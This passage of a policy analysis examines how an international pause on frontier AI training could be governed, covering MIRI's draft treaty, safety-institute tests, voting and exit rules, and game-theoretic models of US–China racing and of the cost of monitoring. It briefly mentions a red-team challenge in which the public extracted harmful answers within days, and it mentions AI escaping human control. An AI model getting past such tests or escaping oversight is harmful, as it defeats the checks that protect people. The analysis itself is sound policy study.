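The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports to the Dialogue, could be more useful. It has 40 members from all UN regions, and its chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's work on evidence, so the Panel will probably not call for a pause. But governments considering one could be more willing to trust its findings because of this restraint.

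### The G20 and the record of the summits

The G20 has a better membership for this purpose than the OECD, the G7 or BRICS. Its members are the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries, including the United States, China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates are not members, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU. However, the G20 has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and it works by consensus. A pause announced at a G20 summit would be a political promise that each government would still have to turn into law. The host also has a lot of influence over who attends. In November 2025, Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami.

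Governments have tried to make progress on AI through summits since the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an expert report every five years, assessed these efforts in a report released on 10 November 2026. It found no progress in the international talks on safety, according to the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, as cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) in *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*. The report says that the declarations have neither legal force nor any effect on behaviour, and that attention has moved from safety to economic gains. It criticises the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and concludes that rules are possible only if the two cooperate. It also finds that states have little consensus on the direction of AI governance,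 which Smith (2026) lists as one of its 12 main findings in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*.

"No progress" is a fair verdict on binding rules but too harsh on the process as a whole. Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test frontier models, and the British institute has published an international scientific report with contributions from 33 countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty based on these institutes.

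### How the options compare

The remaining options are a direct agreement between the United States and China, and a new coalition that writes its own rules.

| Option | Members | Legal force | Who could block a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Recommendation only | More than a third of the states voting |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Binds all UN members | Any of five permanent members, or seven members that withhold their votes |
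| Global Dialogue on AI | 193 states, with companies and others | None | It is a forum for discussion |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Political promise | Any member, in practice |
| US–China agreement | 2 states | Binds both, if it is a treaty | Either |
| New coalition | The states that join | Binds the states that join | Depends on its voting rule |

An agreement between the United States and China would need the fewest signatures and would cover nearly all frontier training, but it would last only until the next competitor caught up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that this would take perhaps a couple of years. If they are right, the two governments could carry out a one-year pause by themselves but would need partners for a five-year one.

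A new coalition could also accommodate Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but has no seat at the UN. Scher and colleagues suggest following the approach already used for Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

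### The MIRI draft: a coalition with two votes

The paper by Scher and colleagues contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty. Every state that joins would belong to the coalition, but only members of its Executive Council would vote. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. The draft leaves those additions to negotiation, and the paper mentions as candidates states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

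The Council would decide everything by consensus. It would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspicious sites, and appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term. The Technical Body would track chips, monitor permitted training and supervise the restrictions on research day to day. Each Council member could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues justify concentrating power in this way by arguing that no AI agreement would be viable without both countries, and that a treaty is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve changes.

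The draft limits a new training run to 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, but these limits could change quickly. The Technical Body could propose a new threshold, which either government could veto. If waiting would endanger security, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

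If tests showed that a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could produce a dangerous model, the Director-General could lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day, and a company in the middle of a larger run would have to stop. After 30 days the limit would return to 10^24 unless the United States and China had both agreed to keep it down. The draft does not make clear whether either country could veto the change during those 30 days, and such a veto would make the emergency power much weaker.

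The United States and China would also control permitted research in other countries. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, and either could refuse. Indonesia, for example, could still adapt a 40-billion-parameter model to a local language, but only if both inspectors signed. The Technical Body could also order a pause in a single run or a class of runs if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

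Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments would take effect once the Council agreed. Normally a change to a treaty binds only the parties that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise, and this one does. A state that joined would therefore be bound by future limits it could not vote on. Modi's complaint about being a "rule-taker" would apply here, and BRICS members have asked for decisions by consensus among all countries.

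The consensus rule also lets either founding government block action against itself. MIRI's Council would need consensus to find that a party had broken the treaty or to approve an inspection, so China could block a finding against China or an inspection there. The draft's inspections are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues also compare their Council to the governing board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, but that board has 35 members and can decide by majority. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

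If relations between Washington and Beijing broke down, the limits would stay in force because neither could change them alone. MIRI would presumably prefer this to a treaty that lapsed in a crisis. But a limit that nobody can lower becomes weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the ban on research failed to slow this, after five years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match a model that needed 243 times as much compute at the start, or about half the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

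### A pause ordered by safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which training may continue until a model fails a test. Government safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it. If the institutes judged a model too dangerous, member states would have to make sure its development paused. The treaty would cover military and civilian models, and its members would have to include the United States and China.

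Suppose an American company began a training run above the threshold. Its cloud provider would report how much compute the company used. The American institute would test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. The company might also have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. Separate auditors would check its security and its procedures for managing risk. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the US government would have to stop the run.

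This treaty would pause one model at a time. A general pause would follow only if every frontier model failed, as under Amodei's proposed law. That makes the treaty easier for companies to accept, and less would be lost if AI turns out to be safer than critics fear. But it also relies heavily on the tests, and the British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

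The proposal places the burden of proof on different parties for different decisions. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But states have to order a pause only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. With present tests, most likely nobody will be sure whether a new frontier model poses an unacceptable risk, and the treaty would need to specify whether training continues in that case.

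The proposal would also need a voting rule, because it does not say what happens if the institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that security concerns may prevent an institute from testing any models in depth except its own country's, and that the others would have to recognise its results. The American institute would then judge American companies' models and its Chinese counterpart would judge Chinese companies' models, so each government would have to rely on its rival's judgement. If any institute could order a pause instead, Beijing could stop an American model, and Washington a Chinese one, on weak evidence. A majority vote would avoid both problems but would let smaller countries stop American or Chinese companies, which neither government is likely to accept.

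The institutes are not yet ready for this role. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under agreements with companies. Tanner and colleagues report that a June 2026 executive order created a separate voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

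Institutes have an advantage over diplomats in updating a threshold. One draft that Scholefield and colleagues review has governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to update the threshold, while other researchers think it could need revising every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an unchanged limit is effectively three times as generous after a year, but only about 20% more generous after two months.

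### How ten votes come out under four rules

Suppose ten states have joined a coalition and vote on whether to begin a pause. The United States and seven others vote in favour, Indonesia abstains and China, a necessary state, votes against. The result depends on the rule:

- **Unanimity** requires every member to vote yes. The pause fails, and Indonesia's abstention would have been enough to defeat it.
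- **Consensus** means that nobody formally objects. Indonesia's abstention does no harm, but China's objection blocks the pause.
- **A three-quarters vote with a right to object** produces a pause, since eight of ten is 80%, or 89% if abstentions do not count. But China can file an objection and stay outside it. The International Whaling Commission has a rule of this kind.
- **A majority that includes both Washington and Beijing** fails, because Beijing voted no.

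None of these rules produces an effective pause. Three prevent a pause from starting, and the three-quarters rule starts one without the state whose participation matters most.

The rules differ more when the objection comes from a state whose absence would not endanger a pause. Suppose Colombia is such a state, and it votes against a pause while China votes in favour. Unanimity and consensus let Colombia block the pause for everyone. The three-quarters rule lets Colombia stay out, and the Washington–Beijing rule binds it to the pause despite its vote.

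India is a harder case because it could become a necessary state during a long pause, and the Washington–Beijing rule would then bind it against its will. India would need to have accepted that rule when it joined, and it could still withdraw. A voting rule can therefore stop unimportant objections from blocking a pause, but a necessary state must still consent.

The rule's wording also determines whether an abstention blocks a pause. If China abstained instead of voting no, consensus would allow the pause to begin. The Washington–Beijing rule would allow it only if the treaty let each government block a pause by voting no, as permanent members of the Security Council can block a resolution, rather than requiring both to vote yes.

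The same members would later have to vote on ending the pause. If eight states wanted to end it and China did not, the pause would continue under either a unanimity or a consensus rule. A state thinking about joining therefore has to consider whether other members could hold it to the pause after it wanted to resume development.

### What existing treaties say about ending

Finke examined the exit clauses of eight sets of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of the agreements specifies a point at which its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty ends. The clauses mainly cover how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied state may leave.

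Arms treaties vary widely in how they end and how states can leave them. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, ran for 15 years, with the option of five-year extensions, and let either country leave with six months' notice. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, notice from a single state ended the treaty for everyone two years later. The 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons requires 12 months' notice, and a state at war cannot leave until the war is over.

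Nuclear treaties are imperfect models for an AI pause because their parties do not expect research to make nuclear weapons safe. Many supporters of a pause expect research to make AI safer, so their treaty needs a way to recognise when this has happened.

### Conditions for raising the limit

Finke imagines the compute limit rising in steps, and he grades the possible conditions for each increase by four standards. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real risk, even when companies try to meet it with as little effort as possible. Verifiability is how easily everyone can agree that the parties have met it. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves a state to change its mind, and precedent is how well similar clauses have worked before.

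| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
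| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

He considers accuracy the most important standard, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI roughly as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect large benefits from AI. A government that feared AI less would probably give sovereignty more weight.

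A fixed end date is poorly matched to the risk, and companies expecting it could spend the pause preparing to train much larger models immediately afterwards.

A period without incidents shows at most that current systems are under control. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could deliberately cause an incident. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. His high grade for verifiability seems generous here, since he points out that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

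Preparedness scores highest for accuracy. It covers research on making AI safe as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The parties would need a way to measure it, such as a set of solved research problems or a test that a system must pass. But tests can mislead, so a pause that ends when a system passes one could end too soon. In a case Finke describes, paid testers attacked a system for about 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

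Scher and colleagues suggest combining several conditions for ending a pause, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligent systems, and strong controls on misuse. They think meeting these conditions could take decades. Combining conditions makes a premature end less likely, but it also gives anyone who wants the pause to continue more chances to argue that one hasn't been met.

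### Finke's five-year plan

Finke recommends deciding on the condition during the pause, because nobody can yet specify the right one. The agreement would limit training for five years. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end.

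The approach comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before agreeing on specific limits. Finke reverses the order, putting limits first and conditions later, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

The plan gives a lot of power to any state that wants to resume. Finke's example has 33 parties, the members of NATO plus China. If an extension required all of them to agree, one refusal after five years would end the pause. He also suggests a version in which only some parties must agree. If those were the United States and China, the decision would be much like one by MIRI's Council, except that disagreement would end the pause instead of prolonging it.

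A government that mainly fears a catastrophe should prefer limits that continue until both countries agree to lift them, while one that mainly fears being trapped in the agreement should prefer limits that expire. Governments would probably sign Finke's version more readily, but it sets a date on which the race could start again.

### How much notice a departing state should give

A party that gives notice of withdrawal must keep to the limits until the notice period ends. A longer period better protects the other parties from a sudden breakout, but it also makes the departing state wait longer to exceed the limits if an outsider is catching up.

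Finke's four-month notice period matches the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. If a party gave notice on the day an outsider with enough chips started building, it could resume training at about the time the outsider's data centre opened. If it detected the construction two months late, it would resume about two months after the opening. Four months is a cautious figure, because the fastest planned schedule for the largest data centres is 12 months. The notice period is also short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86. It could be longer if the parties could reliably see or prevent an outsider's build-up, and it would have to be shorter if construction got faster.

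MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. Even after it left, the other states could act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make it very difficult to break out by withdrawing, but it's hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting them. If an outsider were gaining ground, MIRI's Council could respond better by raising the limits for both countries, without either leaving. Finke would drop his withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

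### Who would judge that the condition is met?

In Finke's plan, an expert organisation proposes the conditions and governments accept them. The treaty would still have to name someone to examine the evidence later and say whether the parties had met the conditions. Companies that want to resume training would have an interest in the answer, and so would governments. A government whose country had more chips might be too quick to find that the risk had fallen, and one still building up its supply might be too slow.

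A council of experts would know more, but governments might disagree with it about how much risk to accept. The council would therefore be better suited to deciding narrow questions, such as whether a system had withstood a specified attack.

The UN's Scientific Panel could help with such questions, and its refusal to recommend policies would suit the role. But its three-year mandate is shorter than Finke's five-year pause, and it would need access to secret information that companies and governments may not want to give to 40 people from around the world. The safety institutes are better placed to run the tests, but they answer to the governments with the most at stake. MIRI's Technical Body would have that access, but the US and China could agree to dismiss its head, and either could veto its findings.

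One compromise would be to let experts report on the facts and give governments a fixed period to respond. The limit could rise by a set amount 90 days after a positive finding unless the United States or China objected and publicly explained why it disputed the evidence. Either country could still prolong the pause this way, but neither could resume development simply by declaring that the danger had passed.

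## Can rivals who do not trust each other both gain from a pause?

Two governments that distrust each other completely can still both be better off if neither builds more powerful AI. Whether they will stop depends on what each expects to gain by carrying on while the other stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on this choice. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes about an unnamed leader and follower. With the United States and China in their places, the payoffs look like this, with the American one first:

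| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each state values its survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4. If both pause or both race, they split control equally, and a state that races alone gets all of it. Racing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. If both pause, each has survival and half of control, worth 3, so its expected payoff is 90% of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5. A state that races alone has survival and full control, worth 5, so its expected payoff is 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.

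This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by choosing the selfish option, whatever the other side does. If China pauses, the United States gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they both paused. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing in this form before rejecting it.

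### How fear of catastrophe changes the choice

In Gan's example, one racing state doubles the chance of catastrophe and a second racer doubles it again. Suppose instead that one unrestrained developer is as dangerous as two. With Gan's other numbers, each state would then get:

| Chance of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% if one races, 40% if both do | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
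| 40% if anyone races | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Do what the other does |
| 80% if anyone races | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Pause, whatever the other does |

When the risk from any racer is 40%, a state does worse by racing alone than if both pause, but it still does better by joining a race than by being the only one to pause. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare. Neither state gains by cheating on an honest partner, but each may doubt that the other will keep its word. With these numbers, a state should pause if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. The dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk from any racer passes 34%, and above 70% a state does better to pause whatever the other does.

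Two governments could therefore agree on how dangerous a race is and still disagree about a pause. A government that thinks the danger comes from haste will expect that a country developing AI without rivals could be careful, and will want to be that country. A government that shares MIRI's view expects a catastrophe no matter who builds superintelligence, so it has no reason to want to build it first.

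*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a different model. It assumes a 15% chance that a state which wins by racing loses control of its system, and it varies the harm this would cause, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck matters little, the paper's formulas make racing the only stable outcome if the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a win, the first threshold would fall to about 0.8. With a wide capability gap, the leader may be frightened enough to pause while the follower races to overtake it.

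Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' fear of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite expert letters, polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. In its model, the severity of a disaster does not affect when a state deploys advanced AI, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely. In a nuclear standoff, waiting does preserve the peace, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The paper's argument holds if the rival will race anyway. Gan's formulas give a similar result when one racer is as dangerous as two, since the value a state puts on survival then does not affect whether it should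 race against a racing rival. But the argument fails if one state's restraint makes the other's more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan then asks whether monitoring could get two states in a prisoner's dilemma to keep an agreement. That depends on how much time a state has to react to cheating, so Gan first models how fast a follower can catch up with a leader that has stopped.

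The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, meaning that it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. By the end, only the follower's own research carries it forward. If its own research runs at a steady speed, the catch-up time in months is

T = ln(1 + u) / d

where d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the progress from diffusion divided by the progress from own research at the moment the leader stops. Consider a follower that was keeping pace six months behind and owed four-fifths of its progress to diffusion. Then u is 4, and it needs about 12 months to cover the six-month lead.

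Gan assumes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, taking them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. From these, Gan calculates that 81% of the follower's progress must come from diffusion in the full model. If diffusion supplied none of it, the follower would catch up in six months. Nobody has measured this share for China, which lags the United States by roughly the six months Gan assumes.

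The full model adds growing compute. Both states stop developing more capable AI during the pause, but they keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The later a follower starts cheating, the more chips it has. After 12 months of the pause it would need only 8.6 months to pass the frozen leader, and after 24 months only 5.7, although the visible gap between the two hasn't changed. The leader's *response window*, the time it has to act after a breakout begins, is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own development. In the model, a treaty that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking.

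### What monitoring has to achieve, and at what price

A state that breaks out of the pause is gambling that the other state won't discover it within the response window. If the other state does, it restarts development, and both end up in a race worth 1.0 to each. If it doesn't, the state that broke out gets 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so the chance of timely discovery has to be at least 32% to make breaking out the worse choice. The threat to restart is believable because racing late is worth 1.0, while continuing to wait is worth only 0.6.

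Monitoring also costs something. Gan measures it by how often per month it would be expected to expose a breakout, and assumes that each state pays 27 for each expected discovery per month. At the start of the pause, deterrence needs about 0.032 discoveries per month, or one every 31 months on average, which costs each state 0.86. Neither will pay more than it gains by cooperating, which is 2.5 minus 1.0, or 1.5. An agreement is therefore possible only if enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs no more than either state gains. As the window shrinks, monitoring has to work faster and costs more:

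| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per state | Payoff from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both states would rather race once the payoff falls below 1.0, which happens at month 18.9, when the window drops below 6.9 months. No agreement can start if monitoring costs twice as much, while cooperation holds to month 31.8 if it costs half as much. The agreement doesn't fail then, because Gan assumes a 36-month pause and a cheat no longer has time to overtake the leader before it ends.

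If the leader takes two months to restart after a discovery, cooperation holds only to month 10.9. If both states also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and holds to month 25.5. All of these dates fall well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

Deterrence here means only that cheating brings no gain on average. With the cheapest sufficient monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if both states spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring at the start, a breakout would succeed about half the time. To keep the chance below 10%, a government would have to spend 5.2 at Gan's price for monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments that fear a successful breakout more than Gan's payoffs imply would probably find the model's agreement far too weak.

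### Why equal rivals have less time

A follower with strong research of its own doesn't slow down when the leader stops. Gan's model includes a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it. That follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterrence then takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either state would pay for at the baseline price. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

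States with equal capability have no buffer against cheating, because any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If it takes 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, cooperation holds until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, cooperation never starts.

A strong leader also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the leader would get 55% of control instead of 50%, the follower gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so cooperation holds only to month 10.8. At 60%, it holds only to month 2.9. American chip controls could therefore give Washington more time to respond to a breakout but give Beijing less reason to agree to a pause. Gan does not model the two effects together, so the net result is unclear.

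### How much weight the dates can bear

These dates are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and several of the risks and speeds come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The general finding that growing compute shrinks the response window is much more reliable than any of the specific dates.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed danger of a race. Danger gives states a reason to agree, but too much of it can weaken the threat that keeps them to the agreement. The simulated risk of a full-speed race is 80%, twice the figure in the payoff table. At that level, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research eventually lowers the risk enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation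 is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only to month 0.1.

The benefit of a pause depends on what happens once one state finishes developing the most advanced AI. Gan's main case assumes that the danger from the other state's AI ends at that point, perhaps because the winner intervenes. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other state instead continues its development to the end, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%.

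Gan also treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that didn't respond until the scheduled end of the pause would still reach the most advanced AI first. A follower that cared only about finishing first would therefore gain little by cheating, and the agreement would be easier to keep than one would expect from the dates.

### What inspections give away

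Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it reveals. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that revealing those secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state wants to check that another isn't secretly arming. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

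If states can check each other's compliance from outside, for instance by satellite, they can agree without inspections. If they can't, they need inspections that satisfy both conditions, and sometimes no inspections do. If the two conditions didn't conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

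Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how the tension can make an agreement fail. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow it. So the inspections never convinced the world that Iraq had permanently given up its programmes.

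Frontier AI is easy to inspect in some ways and hard in others. The largest data centres are few and conspicuous, much like the plants that produce material for nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman consider those plants easier to inspect than the workshops that could turn the material into bombs. But a forbidden training run can look like ordinary computing from outside, and the same building may hold model weights, unpublished methods and military work. An inspector who could read the code running on the chips could confirm compliance, but could also learn how to copy the model.

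If we added to Gan's example a fixed security loss of 0.3 for each state that opens its data centres, cooperation would hold for about 12 months instead of 19. With a loss above 0.64, it could not begin. Coe and Vaynman describe a harsher problem, in which more intrusive monitoring can reveal more secrets and so increase the loss. They leave the budget for inspections out of their model because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of arms. If the same is true of AI, cheaper inspections would help less than Gan's results suggest, and less revealing ones would help more.

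### Treaties that enforce themselves

No court could force the United States or China to keep a pause agreement. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties with the same problem. Such a treaty lasts only if its members do better by complying, and if they would actually carry out their threatened response to a breach.

Gan's agreement meets the first condition as long as monitoring is affordable, but is weaker on the second. One of Barrett's models requires a treaty to be *renegotiation-proof*, which roughly means that the members would not all prefer to drop the punishment after a breach. In Gan's payoff table, punishing a breakout gives each state 1.0, while a renewed pause would give each 2.5. The cheat could therefore offer to resume the pause, and the other state would gain by accepting. If the cheat expects this, the threat to restart deters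 it much less. Gan avoids the problem by assuming that a state which breaks out can't stop until the contest is over. A real treaty might attach a penalty to forgiveness, for example by requiring the cheat to give up chips before the pause resumes.

Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) summarise a later paper by Barrett, which found that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate relatively easily. That is a good reason to try to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Strong monitoring can do this by making cheating less rewarding than compliance, and so can evidence that a state racing alone would endanger itself.

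### What a third state changes

Suppose a third state is as capable as the United States and China. States that race split control equally, all three split it if nobody races, and the risk is 40% whether two or three of them race. With Gan's other numbers, the payoffs become:

| | Third state pauses | Third state races |
|---|---|---|
| US and China both pause | All three get 1.9 | US and China get 0.6 each, third state gets 3.2 |
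| Only one of them races | Racer gets 3.2, the others 0.6 each | The two racers get 1.0 each, the other 0.4 |
| US and China both race | US and China get 1.0 each, third state gets 0.4 | All three get 0.6 |

If the third state races, the United States and China get 0.6 each whether they both pause or both race. They gain nothing by agreeing to pause, so they have no reason to pay for monitoring.

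If the third state joins, the agreement is possible but harder to keep. Each member's payoff from a joint pause falls to 1.9, because three states now share control, but a lone cheat still gets 3.2. The chance of discovering cheating in time therefore has to rise from 32% to 50%. At Gan's baseline price, this would be affordable only with a response window of more than 14 months, and the original window was never longer than 12.

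If the other two states would pause regardless, the third would do better to stay out, since it would get 3.2 instead of 1.9. If they would not pause unless it joined, it would do better to join, since staying out would lead to a three-way race in which it would get 0.6.

All this assumes that the third state could reach the frontier during the pause. If it couldn't, the original two-state table would still describe the choice. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding players would leave less room for a moratorium, though they have not modelled this. Barrett finds that self-enforcing environmental treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. A short AI pause has an advantage over such treaties because few states could defeat it.

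### Can a pact work without trust?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that rivals can both gain from a pause without trusting each other. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible but unnecessary. Cheating only has to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater to make compliance the better strategy. Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which work would slow or stop when those signs appeared. They would not need to share values or agree on a permanent limit on the speed of AI development.

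Gan's model supports the argument that detection need not be certain, since it requires only a 32% chance of timely discovery. David Sacks objects that the United States can neither trust China nor verify its promises. If he is demanding proof of compliance, his standard is too high, but he could still be right if inspectors would not achieve even 32%.

But the model also shows why a good agreement might fail. Even after both states have signed and paid for monitoring, mutual racing remains an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither state could do better by changing course alone. If Washington or Beijing expects the other to cheat, it should cheat too. For the agreement to hold, each government has to think the other is likely enough to comply, though it doesn't have to believe the other is friendly.

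Better monitoring lets a state comply with less confidence that the other will. With Gan's payoffs and a 32% chance of timely discovery, a state should comply only if it is certain that the other will. If the chance of discovery is 50%, it should comply if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to do so. That much monitoring costs slightly more than the two states would pay at the baseline price, but they could easily afford it at half the price. Wagman is therefore largely right that detection can replace trust, provided the states buy more monitoring than the minimum needed to deter cheating.

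Enough danger can also make racing unstable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. At low risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. At high risk, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. The intermediate range can be wide. If a rival's progress hurts a firm half as much as the firm's own progress helps it, racing stops being stable only at twice the risk at which keeping pace first becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

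These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. If progress stays hidden until a model is deployed, both firms racing is always a possible outcome, even at high risk. Pacing can still survive at intermediate risk, but only if progress stays hidden briefly, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds.

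## How could compliance be checked without a shared inspectorate?

To check whether a rival has also paused, a government needs to know where the rival's AI chips are, what they are running, and what the rival's researchers are working on. Each of these is harder to find out than the one before, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories, while a research idea may exist only in someone's notes.

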